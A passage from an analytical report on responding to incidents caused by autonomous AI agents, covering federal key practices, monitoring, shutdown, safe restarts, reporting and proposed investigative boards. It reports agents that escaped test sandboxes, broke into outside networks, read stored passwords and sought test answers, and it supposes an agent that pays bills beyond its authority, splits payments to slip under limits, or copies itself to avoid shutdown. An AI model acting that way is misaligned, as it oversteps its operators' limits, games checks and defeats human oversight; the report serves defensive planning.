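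The agencies also recommend outside auditors and evaluators who, according to CyberScoop, would assess the company's controls and its monitoring of agents during tests. The agencies thus partly agree with the critics who want developers to look beyond the few research groups they already use, though auditing controls is a different job from investigating an incident.

### Detecting, recording and stopping

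The third practice is monitoring for unexpected activity, and the fourth is validating and securing the monitors. Validation is needed because a lack of alerts could mean either that nothing has happened or that the monitor has missed something. A developer can test the monitor by staging forbidden behaviour and checking whether it triggers an alert. The monitor also needs protection from the agents it watches, since an agent that can take over an internal service might be able to interfere with the software that records its actions.

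CyberScoop reported that the agencies cautioned against relying only on AI systems to monitor and restrain the models in a test. The sentence it quoted in support makes a narrower point, about the use of AI to attack controls. Experts told the outlet that a combination of human oversight, technical controls and AI monitoring worked best. That seems right, because people cannot read all the records and technical controls failed during the summer.

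The fifth practice covers evidence. For a control incident, the most valuable records are likely to be those an ordinary investigation might not keep, such as the agent's instructions, its written reasoning, the tools it used and its messages to other agents. Without them, investigators could prove that an agent entered a server but not whether anyone had told it to, so they could not tell whether the event was a control incident. Keeping the records matters as much as collecting them. Anthropic found its April incident three months later only because it still had the records of the test.

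The sixth practice is to mitigate and shut down undesired activity. NIST, NSA and CISA advise organisations to consult and apply the practices continuously throughout an incident, so they need not finish the fifth before beginning the sixth. Hale summarised the response stage as gathering evidence and then shutting the activity down, which follows the numbering, but that order would be dangerous. On 19 July, OpenAI's agents were reading stored passwords and keys before staff had stopped the tests. If the system records evidence automatically, staff can stop the agent at once and analyse the evidence afterwards.

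Most of the work for a fast shutdown belongs in the preparation stage. The agencies want operators to build ways of rapidly blocking, containing or ending an agent's activity. They also want operators to write a control policy that sets out the response to particular scenarios, and to use software to enforce it automatically. For instance, the policy might be to end a closed test if it makes any connection to an unknown outside address, so that nobody has to decide during the incident whether the research is worth the risk.

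According to CyberScoop, the agencies also want senior executives to hear about the risks and then be more personally involved in deciding whether to pause or restart a project. This could delay a pause if staff think only an executive can order one. A better arrangement would let software or on-call staff stop an agent immediately and reserve the decision to restart for executives. OpenAI's new 30-minute rule for on-call staff is compatible with this arrangement.

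### The conditions for restarting

The seventh practice is that operators should verify and strengthen containment before they let agents resume. This adds a condition to ordinary incident response, where recovery mostly means returning systems to normal use. The best argument for it is OpenAI's restart on 7 July, after which agents quickly reached the internet again. Closing the known hole had made the containment as strong as OpenAI previously believed it was, but that was still too weak for agents that were good at finding new holes.

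Verifying the fix could be as simple as running the same agents in the repaired environment, disconnected from any real outside network, to see whether they escape again. If they don't, that is still limited evidence that the fix works, because the agents may behave differently in a later test and a newer model may find a route that the older one missed.

OpenAI had proposed a broader condition less than three weeks earlier. Its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, dated 28 September, argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any reinforcement learning run (training by trial and reward) on a frontier model. Ideally the documentation would be a safety case, a comprehensive, evidence-based argument about the risks like those used in aviation and nuclear power. OpenAI's early guidelines cover technical safeguards, operational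 practices and the investigation of misalignment incidents.

OpenAI would thus require an argument for safety before any frontier run continues, whether or not something has gone wrong, whereas the agencies' seventh practice concerns restarts after an incident. OpenAI calls safety cases an "aspirational north star" and concedes that they are hard to make rigorous for AI, because each new level of capability brings unforeseen complications. The agencies' narrower condition is easier to meet and easier for an outsider to check.

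### Telling victims, the government and the public

Three of the ten practices concern reporting. The eighth is to coordinate with affected parties. If a victim hasn't noticed the break-in, as with two of Anthropic's three victims, this is the only way it will find out. Coordination also lets both sides compare records, as Hugging Face and OpenAI eventually did.

The ninth practice is to notify the government, which heard about the attack from the victim in July. An operator can usually add details that a victim cannot, such as which model was involved and whether any copy is still active. But an operator can report only what it has noticed, so notification depends heavily on good monitoring.

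Legal risk may also discourage companies from reporting incidents, because the 2015 information-sharing law would not protect an operator from a lawsuit over the damage its agent did. The law covers only information shared for a cybersecurity purpose, so it probably would not apply to a report about an agent that made unauthorised payments without breaking into anything, even though the wider definition of a control incident includes such events.

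The tenth practice is sharing information publicly. Publicity can bring other incidents to light. For example, OpenAI's announcement prompted Anthropic's search. The timing needs care, because an early announcement could describe a flaw that other companies have not yet fixed.

### How the key practices differ from the 2025 playbook

CISA and the NSA's AI centre worked on both documents. Both are voluntary, but they are written for different readers and mostly cover different events.

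| | 2025 playbook | October 2026 key practices |
|---|---|---|
| Main audience | Security staff at organisations that develop, supply or use AI | Organisations that train or test highly capable agents |
| Definition | Someone or something endangers an AI system, or systems and data tied to it, without lawful authority | An agent takes significant actions that nobody instructed and that breach its operator's limits |
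| Scope | Cybersecurity only; AI safety excluded | Any field in which an agent acts, including physical equipment and payments |
| Who reports | Mainly the victim or another company that has found a threat | The operator of the agent |
| What it asks for | Information about attacks, with a detailed checklist | Controls, drills, monitoring, shutdown, safe restarts and reports |

The key practices cover some risks to life, health and property, which CISA had excluded from the playbook. The agencies give unauthorised control of physical equipment as an example of a control incident, and an agent that moves machinery without permission could endanger all three. The key practices still do not cover AI safety in general. A medical chatbot that gives a dangerous answer has probably not exceeded any limit on its task, so neither document would help much. Japan's definition would include this case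 because it covers behaviour that departs from safety standards.

The key practices also address some of what the playbook left out about containment and recovery, but they have no form like the playbook's incident checklist. An operator that wanted to notify the government of a control incident could start from that checklist and add the details about agents that it doesn't cover.

In introducing the key practices, the agencies say the practices build on NIST's Cybersecurity Framework and SP 800-61r3, but do not connect them to the playbook or the two exercises behind it. CISA's staff may still have drawn on what they learned in 2024 without mentioning it.

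A NIST workshop held on 14 May 2026, two months before the break-in at Hugging Face, is a more plausible influence. More than 400 people from government, industry and universities attended. According to NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026), a bulletin of 2 November announcing the report on the event, the workshop covered attacks on AI systems as well as harm from misuse, malfunction and unintended actions. NIST was therefore already considering incidents that involve no attacker before the summer. The bulletin attributes the work to a federal directive and links to the AI Action Plan of 2025.

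NIST plans to update its incident-response guidelines, including SP 800-61, and to explore new resources to help model developers prepare. It also intends to work on evidence, information sharing and the division of responsibilities among developers, deployers and users. The work on responsibilities is badly needed. If a company rents an agent that breaks into a supplier's network, the company set the task, but the developer may hold the records and be the only one able to withdraw the model. A revised SP 800-61 could also address the gaps in detection and containment that the Japan AI Safety Institute identified in January.

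### Reactions and the missing guide for victims

CyberScoop called the document the federal government's most detailed guidance on securing the environments where developers test AI. CyberScoop also noted that security experts had found technical controls and outside monitoring lacking in that summer's tests. The practices are voluntary, so no agency can penalise a company for ignoring them, and the companies that most need them may be the least likely to pay for them.

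Parnes (2026) made a sharper criticism in the TechRadar opinion piece *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, arguing that the guidance leaves victims dangerously exposed. The criticism is partly justified, because all ten practices are tasks for the organisation that runs the agent, and a victim benefits only if that organisation notices the incident, decides to call and knows whom to call. A company with an intruder in its network can still use NIST's general guide and report to CISA under the playbook, but it has no advice on the problem Hugging Face had, which was to work out whose agent it was facing and get it turned off.

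Newer federal advice for victims concerns agents that criminals control. On 30 November CISA issued an alert about agentic offensive frameworks, software that lets attackers carry out intrusions with AI agents. Zurier (2026), in *US agencies issue guidance on agentic offensive frameworks*, reported CISA's view that these tools let attackers target more organisations, faster and by more varied routes, without changing their methods or the weaknesses they exploit. The next day the FBI's director promoted a six-step approach called Countershift, meant partly to streamline how intrusions are reported.

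An agent working for a criminal is following instructions, so its attack is not a control incident. But the victim would see much the same thing as in a control incident, a fast intruder that tries many routes at once. A security team cannot wait to find out which kind of attack it faces before responding, but the answer changes what it should do next. If the agent has escaped from a test, for example, the company running the test will probably want to stop it.

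### The White House Accord and its deadlines

The key practices came out less than three weeks after the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments that companies signed with President Trump on 29 September 2026. An executive order issued the same day told federal agencies to call AI "super intelligence" without changing the legal definition, as the law firm Arnold & Porter explained in *What's In A Name?* (2026). This is why the key practices use unfamiliar terms for AI agents that already exist.

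On 3 December the White House set deadlines for the commitments. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX have agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December, and minimum standards for internal controls are due by 31 January 2027, according to the Reuters report *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026). The six companies include all four developers that disclosed break-ins by their own models over the summer.

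So the auditors are due a month before the standards. During January they could provisionally audit against the key practices, at least the parts they can check directly. An auditor can see whether a test environment blocks unapproved addresses, ask for the results of the last drill, or request a demonstration of the shutdown system. It will be harder to judge whether a company was right to decide that an agent's action was not "significant" without a common severity score.

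The auditors will also need to look beyond the six companies. Irregular, which supplied the environment for Anthropic's tests, is not one of them, but a misunderstanding between Irregular and Anthropic left Claude connected to the internet.

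## Where incident response fits autonomous AI and where it does not

An auditor who asks an AI company for its list of incidents needs to know what counts as one, but current definitions differ. Suppose a pump manufacturer uses an AI agent to pay its suppliers. The agent has its own valid bank login and instructions to match each bill with an order, pay the bills that match, and keep the number of overdue bills low. It pays twelve bills, totaling $180,000, that the purchasing manager has disputed because the parts were faulty. Under company policy, only she can release a disputed bill. Nobody told the agent to pay these bills, and no outsider tricked it. Paying them was the quickest way to reduce the number of overdue bills.

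### One set of payments under four definitions

Under the 2025 playbook's definition, an incident must endanger the confidentiality, integrity or availability of an AI system or of systems and data tied to it. The agent's login was genuine, the bank's computers worked normally, and nobody saw information they should not have seen, so the payments probably don't qualify. They might if the agent had falsified the company's records by marking the disputes as settled to get the bills paid. Even then, the company would have to decide whether an agent with permission to edit those records had acted "without lawful authority".

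The broader federal definition of an incident, in section 3552 of title 44 of the U.S. Code, also covers violations of law, security policies, security procedures and acceptable use policies. A rule about disputed bills is a purchasing policy, so it is still unclear whether breaking it counts as an incident. The manufacturer could settle this by adding a sentence on the agent's payment limits to its acceptable use policy.

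Japan's definition covers behaviour that departs from ethical norms or safety standards and exceeds the risk the company tolerates. A payment rule is not obviously a safety standard, but the Japan AI Safety Institute presumably means to include such cases, because it mentions losses from agents' automated transactions as a possible result of AI incidents. The October 2026 definition fits best because the agent took uninstructed actions that broke its operator's limits, and NIST, NSA and CISA give unauthorised financial transactions as an example. The only question is whether $180,000 is "significant" to this company.

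| Definition | Are the payments an incident? | Words that decide | If a supplier had hidden an instruction in a bill |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 playbook | Probably not | "confidentiality, integrity, or availability" | Yes |
| 44 U.S.C. 3552 | Only if the limit is in a security or acceptable use policy | "acceptable use policies" | Yes |
| Japan | Yes, if the loss exceeds what the company tolerates | "risk tolerance" | Still yes, on the same condition |
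| October 2026 | Yes, if significant | "uninstructed" | No, an attacker directed it |

A hidden instruction would change three of the four answers, but the bank statement would look the same. The manufacturer's staff should therefore start responding before they classify the event.

NIST had tried to separate these cases before the summer. At its workshop in May 2026, *AI Incident Management* (Raunak and Cihon, 2026) proposed one category for attacks on AI, using the playbook's definition, and another for harm that AI causes through misuse or malfunction. The summer's incidents did not fit neatly into these categories. Raunak and Cihon listed reward hacking, in which a model gets a good score by means its designers did not intend, as a malfunction. OpenAI's agents did something very similar when they looked for test answers, but in doing so they also compromised the security of an AI platform.

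### An attacker who leaves traces

Responders usually assume that somebody attacked and left traces that other organisations can search for. This was partly true of the break-in at Hugging Face, where investigators found machine and account names. The pump manufacturer has no such traces. Its own agent made the payments, through the usual connection, to suppliers it had paid before, so there is no address to block.

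In another talk at the May workshop, *800-61 and potential updates for AI cybersecurity incidents*, Nelson (2026) listed target, deceiver and force multiplier as the roles AI could play in an incident. As a deceiver or force multiplier, AI works for an attacker or a defender. None of the roles fits an agent that causes an incident on nobody's behalf, although In-Q-Tel had already counted reported AI incidents and found that most had no attacker.

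The manufacturer could still share the model's version, the wording of the instruction about overdue bills, and the agent's permissions. Another company using the same model could then test it with a few fake disputed bills. *From Reactive Containment to Proactive Assurance* (2026), an analysis of the 2026 incidents, supports sharing this kind of detail. It argues that the word "rogue" hides causes that engineers can address, such as a narrow objective, powerful tools, reduced safeguards or poor escalation. It also warns that blaming the wrong cause can lead to the wrong repair.

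The Institute for Security and Technology's *AI Loss of Control Risk* proposes seven warning signs in an AI system's behaviour, including scheming, manipulation and deception. These could help a developer decide what to watch for, but they would make poor alerts. An analyst can search a log for a file's fingerprint in seconds, whereas deciding whether an agent deceived somebody takes judgement and much more context.

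### Access without permission

Security teams put much of their effort into catching people who use accounts that aren't theirs. This is still worthwhile, since the agents at Hugging Face used stolen passwords, but it does not help when an agent uses its own login for something outside its task.

Outsiders find this even harder to judge. Greig and Smalley (2026) report in *Lawmakers call on White House to develop defensive AI cyber systems* that several US banks have said they can't tell whether an AI agent is rogue or is collecting data for a customer. The manufacturer's bank would see a valid login and a plausible payment whether the agent was doing its job, going beyond it or working for a thief.

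The main federal hacking law, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, is also a poor fit. It makes a person criminally liable only if they specifically intended to access a computer without authorisation, but in many of the reported cases nobody had asked the agent to hack anything (Johnson, 2026, *House Dems foreshadow an aggressive tone on AI, regulation*).

Accountants have long handled a version of this problem by having one person enter a payment and another approve it. The manufacturer could set its payment system to hold any disputed bill until the manager releases it from her own account, which the agent cannot use. *From Reactive Containment to Proactive Assurance* likewise recommends that no action by an agent should cross an authorised boundary unless something independent of the agent allows it.

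That control would have stopped all twelve payments, but it would not catch every bad decision. *AIR* (2026), a paper on incident response for AI agents, points out that whether an action is safe often depends on intent and context. A fixed rule can't distinguish a payment made a month early that would keep a struggling supplier in business from one that would leave the manufacturer short of cash for wages.

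### The logs and the agent's own account

The manager will want to know why the agent paid. The bank statement is good evidence of what the agent did, because the agent could not edit it. The agent's own explanation is much weaker evidence, because a language model will usually offer a plausible reason when asked, whether or not that reason affected the decision. A log that the agent wrote has the same weakness.

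Human intruders also lie and delete logs, so careful security teams already copy their records to a machine that an intruder can't reach. That practice works for AI agents with little change. A thief's motive rarely changes how a company repairs its servers, but responders need to know why an agent acted, because the repair depends on whether it misread the dispute, followed a hidden instruction or knowingly ignored the rule.

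The Japan AI Safety Institute notes that an agent's decisions are spread across planning, calls to outside services and updates to its memory, which makes it hard to find the step where the agent went wrong. In December 2026, Britain's AI Security Institute reported in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* that frontier models are becoming harder to oversee.

The agent's account may be a useful lead, but responders need to check it. If the agent says it didn't notice the dispute, engineers can give a copy of the agent the same bills with the dispute in capital letters at the top. They should repeat the test, because the output varies. If the copy keeps paying, the explanation was probably wrong. The engineers will need a complete record of what the agent read that night, made by software the agent can't control.

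### Shutdown as the end of the event

Switching off the agent prevents it from making new decisions, but it does not bring back the $180,000 and may not cancel payments the agent has scheduled for Friday. According to *AIR*, ordinary incident response is hard to transfer to agents partly because the side effects of their actions can accumulate across several steps and tools. Before anyone uses the agent, the company should list what would continue after it is switched off, including scheduled payments and tasks it has given to other agents.

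Staff also need to remove the cause before they switch the agent back on. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (Gruetzemacher, 2026) separates containment, which halts an event, from neutralisation, which eliminates the threat. If staff lift containment without neutralisation, they face the same threat as before. The paper is about catastrophes, but the point applies equally to a payments department. In this case, neutralisation might mean rewriting the instruction about overdue bills and removing the agent's power to pay disputed ones.

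The AI Kill Switch Act, a bipartisan House bill, would require the largest developers to be able to shut down, throttle or suspend their most advanced models, according to *OpenAI cyber incident fuels Capitol Hill action* from the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu. It would apply to companies that earn at least $500 million a year from AI, and generally to models that took at least $100 million of computing resources to develop. Penalties could reach $20 million a day.

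Throttling could be a useful middle course when a developer is unsure how serious an incident is. Suspending a whole model because of one payment agent would also stop every other customer's work, so the manufacturer needs its own switch for its agent. Neither the developer's switch nor the manufacturer's would affect a copy of an open-weight model on somebody else's computer.

### A clean version to restore

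After an ordinary intrusion, the security team can rebuild a server from a copy made before the intruder arrived. NIST, NSA and CISA include these clean recovery baselines among the normal preparations for an incident. They are still valuable for repairing servers that an agent has damaged, but the baseline for the model may contain the fault. Nobody tampered with the manufacturer's agent, so the version the manufacturer installed on the first day would probably pay the same bills if it had the same instructions.

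Recovery is harder still if the agent keeps notes between tasks. It may have recorded that paying disputed bills is a good way to shorten the overdue list, and an agent in another branch may have copied the note. *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* (2026), a survey of research on agents that change as they work, treats blocking a harmful event, repairing the active system and repairing its descendants as separate outcomes. A company that claims to have recovered fully should identify the affected descendants, test whether the bad influence is gone, and disclose what it could not inspect.

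If there is no clean version to restore, the manufacturer can return to safe operation by limiting the agent's authority. The agent could draft payments for a person to approve until it has handled several hundred bills, including disputed ones, without a serious mistake. A developer whose model misbehaves has a harder job, because retraining is expensive and may not remove the behaviour.

### Responders who are fast enough

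The agent could send twelve payments before anyone finished reading an alert about the first. Gruetzemacher thinks some kinds of loss of control could happen faster than people can make decisions. For accidents, he recommends automatic circuit-breakers, like trading halts in stock markets and emergency shutdown systems in nuclear reactors. He argues that organisations could install these now with little political difficulty.

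Incident response adapts fairly well here because automatic blocking is already common. Banks, for example, freeze cards this way after strange purchases. If the manufacturer's system had paused the agent after $30,000 of unusual payments, the company would have kept most of its money. A false alarm would have delayed some suppliers' payments until the morning.

The limit needs careful design, because an agent may get around it without intending to deceive anyone. If the bank refuses payments above $10,000, splitting a $30,000 bill into four is an obvious way to finish the task. The company should limit the total paid to each supplier and test that limit with an agent that has a reason to exceed it. The company also has to decide in advance who can lift the pause, or the on-call employee may lift it just to stop the complaints.

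### The victim as the one who reports

The manufacturer's own agent lost it money, so it has every reason to investigate. But when an agent harms another organisation, the company running the agent may be the only one that knows what happened, and it may expect a lawsuit if it tells anyone. A developer can also be the operator and the victim as well, as OpenAI was in July when its agents read the company's passwords before anyone stopped them.

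In June 2026 OpenAI's agents also broke into a statistics portal that Australia's social services agency uses. *New bill would create federal investigative body for AI-driven hacks* (Johnson, 2026) reports that OpenAI learned of this in August. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said the company did not notify him until 10 September, when it sent its findings to a general government email inbox.

SANS, a cybersecurity training organisation, suggests that companies check whether their response plans cover a breach caused by a supplier's internal test. The plan should list whom to call, what to request and what the company owes its own customers. This is good advice for a victim that knows who was responsible, but it would not have helped the Australians in July, when neither they nor OpenAI had connected the breach to OpenAI.

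The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, distinguished sharing from reporting in another presentation at the May workshop, *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026). Sharing is a continuous exchange that helps everyone learn, while reporting is a formal notification to a designated authority. The 2025 playbook is mainly a system for sharing, and it depends on goodwill. An operator whose agent has harmed a stranger should be required to report the harm to a named recipient by a deadline, because goodwill is least reliable when a company expects to be sued.

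Morgan Plummer of the non-profit Americans for Responsible Innovation made a similar request at a House hearing on 2 December 2026. According to Johnson, she asked Congress to require developers to report serious incidents to federal regulators. If the deadline started when the operator discovered an incident, the report could still come long after the incident itself, since OpenAI took about two months to discover the Australian one. The reporting duty would work only alongside monitoring requirements.

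### The case for extending existing practice

The US agencies and Japan's institute want organisations to build on the incident response they already have. The payment case gives them considerable support. Security teams and accountants already knew how to require a second approver, keep logs out of reach and set automatic limits. They also have on-call staff and know whom to call at the bank. Replacing this with a new system for AI would cost a lot and probably make the first hour of a response worse.

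NIST has been less certain that extending existing guidance is enough. Raunak and Cihon asked the workshop whether that guidance was sufficient and proposed two separate lines of work. One would update cybersecurity practice for attacks on AI, and the other would produce recommendations for misuse and malfunction, focusing on harm to national security and public safety.

The approach depends heavily on someone at the company running the agent being able to see what it is doing, recognise that it is wrong, and stop it. A manufacturer with one payment agent can probably manage this. A developer running thousands of tests at once managed it badly in the summer. The approach offers no way to handle an AI system that nobody can stop.

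### RAND's case for emergency planning

*Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, RAND, 30 July 2025) covers a much worse event, a loss of control over general-purpose AI with "unintended and potentially catastrophic consequences". It identifies what is missing from detection, escalation and containment, and makes recommendations for governments, developers and researchers.

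| Stage | Main gap | Main recommendations |
|---|---|---|
| Detection | No agreement on which capabilities are dangerous or which signs give the best warning | A shared definition and criteria; standard benchmarks; tracking of computing resources |
| Escalation | No clear threshold for starting an emergency response | Clear procedures at developers, with regular exercises; consideration of mandatory reporting; protection for whistleblowers; coordination between countries |
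| Containment | Ordinary security tools may not be enough | Fast, flexible containment measures; more research; validated safety cases; better protection for model weights |

Somani and colleagues also found that governments rely on developers to test and monitor their own models, with little independent checking. A model may behave differently in a test than in ordinary use, and outsiders can modify an open model without anyone watching. Firewalls and malware detection remain essential, but containment might fail if an AI system gained control of significant resources before anyone noticed.

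Somani and colleagues were writing a year before the break-in at Hugging Face, so their evidence consisted of warning signs in research, such as deception, self-preservation and autonomous replication. Incidents in the summer of 2026 bore out two of their concerns. Developers missed some of their own agents' break-ins for weeks or months, and on 27 June OpenAI had no threshold that required its on-call staff to stop the test. None of those incidents was a catastrophe, so they are weaker evidence for the worst outcomes that Somani and colleagues describe.

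The officials who took part in the German, Dutch and French exercises also support the recommendation for an agreed threshold. Their support isn't independent, because RAND Europe helped develop those exercises and Henri van Soest was an author of both reports. The advice is still sensible, because without a common severity scale nobody can use the October 2026 key practices to decide when a company's incident has become a national emergency.

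### The case for an accident investigator

In September 2026, Senator Ed Markey introduced a bill to create a Cybersecurity and AI Board of Investigations, which would investigate incidents and make its findings available to everyone who could prevent a repeat. OpenAI and Anthropic largely control how their own incidents are investigated, including how much METR and Redwood Research can examine and for how long. Markey argued that companies have little incentive to disclose their failures.

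The president would appoint the board's five members to five-year terms, subject to Senate confirmation. No more than three could belong to the same party. The board could subpoena witnesses and would employ engineers, malware analysts and forensic experts. Besides hacks by agents, it would study near misses, weaknesses in the AI supply chain and gaps in federal oversight, according to Johnson. It would not assign legal fault or liability.

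The idea has an American precedent in the Cyber Safety Review Board, which President Biden established in May 2021. At a hearing in the 2023–24 Congress, the chair of a U.S. Senate committee compared its role to that of the National Transportation Safety Board, which responds to plane, car and rail accidents. The cyber board had completed two reviews by then. At that pace, an AI board could study only a tiny fraction of incidents, so it would have to choose cases with lessons for many companies.

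Markey's board would review hacks that affect federal information systems or critical infrastructure. The pump manufacturer's payments would fall outside that scope, because nobody hacked anything. The break-in at Hugging Face might also fall outside it, unless the board counted a platform for sharing models as critical infrastructure. DiMolfetta (2026) reports in *Bipartisan bill would create cyber and AI review board* that a later bipartisan bill would create a review board for cyber and AI incidents.

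Other lawmakers want to assign blame. Senators Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy introduced a bill that would make the developers and operators of agents criminally and civilly liable for hacking incidents (Graham, 2026, *AI firms should be held liable for their models' actions, lawmakers say*). This could give companies a strong reason to improve their controls, but it could also make an engineer much less willing to tell an investigator that she saw an alert and ignored it. Congress could pass both bills, but it would need clear rules on whether prosecutors can use what witnesses tell the board.

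Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute, a non-profit group, told the House hearing that the incidents "trace back to human decisions". People designed the test environments, issued the credentials, set the objectives and supervised the runs, and he thought the law could hold them responsible if they failed to take reasonable care. The payment case fits his description quite well, because somebody told the agent to keep the number of overdue bills low and also gave it the power to pay disputed ones.

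Anthropic's models did not all react the same way to finding a real target. An investigator who looked only at the people and the test environment would miss that difference.

### Where the disagreement lies

A government could adopt most of these proposals together, because they apply at different times. A security team can use its existing methods to stop an agent within minutes. Officials can declare an emergency if the agent spreads, and a board can spend months establishing the cause.

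The harder disagreement is over whom to trust and who has the final say. The US agencies leave detection, severity scoring and shutdown to the operator. Markey doubts that an operator will give a full account of its own failure, so he wants investigators who can demand one. Planning for an emergency requires an authority that can act when an operator is unable or unwilling to stop its system. Markey's view is more convincing given the events of the summer, because the companies' own monitoring missed so much. But an investigative board that arrives weeks later can't replace an operator who knows how to shut the system down.

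People also disagree about how much to spend on an event that has not happened. The Republican congressman Eric Burlison told the December hearing that a rule could take two or three years to develop, and that the technology might look entirely different by then. This is a reasonable objection to detailed technical rules, but it is less persuasive against deciding who may order a data centre to disconnect, since that question will remain whatever models the data centre runs.

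### Systems that resist shutdown

Apollo Research, which studies dangerous behaviour in AI systems, compared 12 scenarios from the literature by severity and persistence in *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025) and sorted them into deviation, bounded loss of control and strict loss of control. Gruetzemacher uses the 2026 *International AI Safety Report*'s definition, which covers only cases where nobody controls the AI and regaining control would be enormously costly or impossible. The pump manufacturer's agent falls far short of this definition. The summer's agents did serious damage, but their operators could shut them down once they understood what was happening.

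Suppose instead that the payment agent detects an order to stop, rents a server with the company's money and copies itself there. Some of the old assumptions would become useful again, because the manufacturer would face an intruder that adapts to its defences and leaves traces such as the server's address. Responders know how to cut off a human intruder's access everywhere at once, before he can react. But the copy might lie dormant on other devices and resume when people relax. Gruetzemacher also expects such a system to try deception or persuasion to avoid eradication.

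He therefore recommends escalating steps for an AI system that deliberately undermines human control. The mildest are closer monitoring and isolating particular systems, and the stronger ones are shutting down networks and denying the AI computing power. At the extreme, governments would shut down power and production, accepting catastrophic collateral damage to prevent an even worse outcome. He would also strengthen food, medicine and power supplies beforehand, partly because leaders are more likely to order a drastic shutdown if they believe people can survive it.

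These measures are largely speculative. Researchers have seen models resist shutdown in experiments, but they have not seen one keep control of computers across a country while people tried to remove it. The case for some preparation is still strong, because no company could lawfully switch off a region's electricity under its own incident-response plan, and officials would have little time to settle who had the authority to do so.

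Governments could base the threshold on whether the operator can confirm that every copy of the agent has stopped, using records the agent cannot alter. An operator that can't confirm this within a few hours would have to call a national duty officer, who could ask cloud companies to look for more copies. Operators would sometimes have to call about a harmless agent. The rule would also have applied to OpenAI in July, when the company found one more version from the research model's family ten days after it began shutting down its tests.
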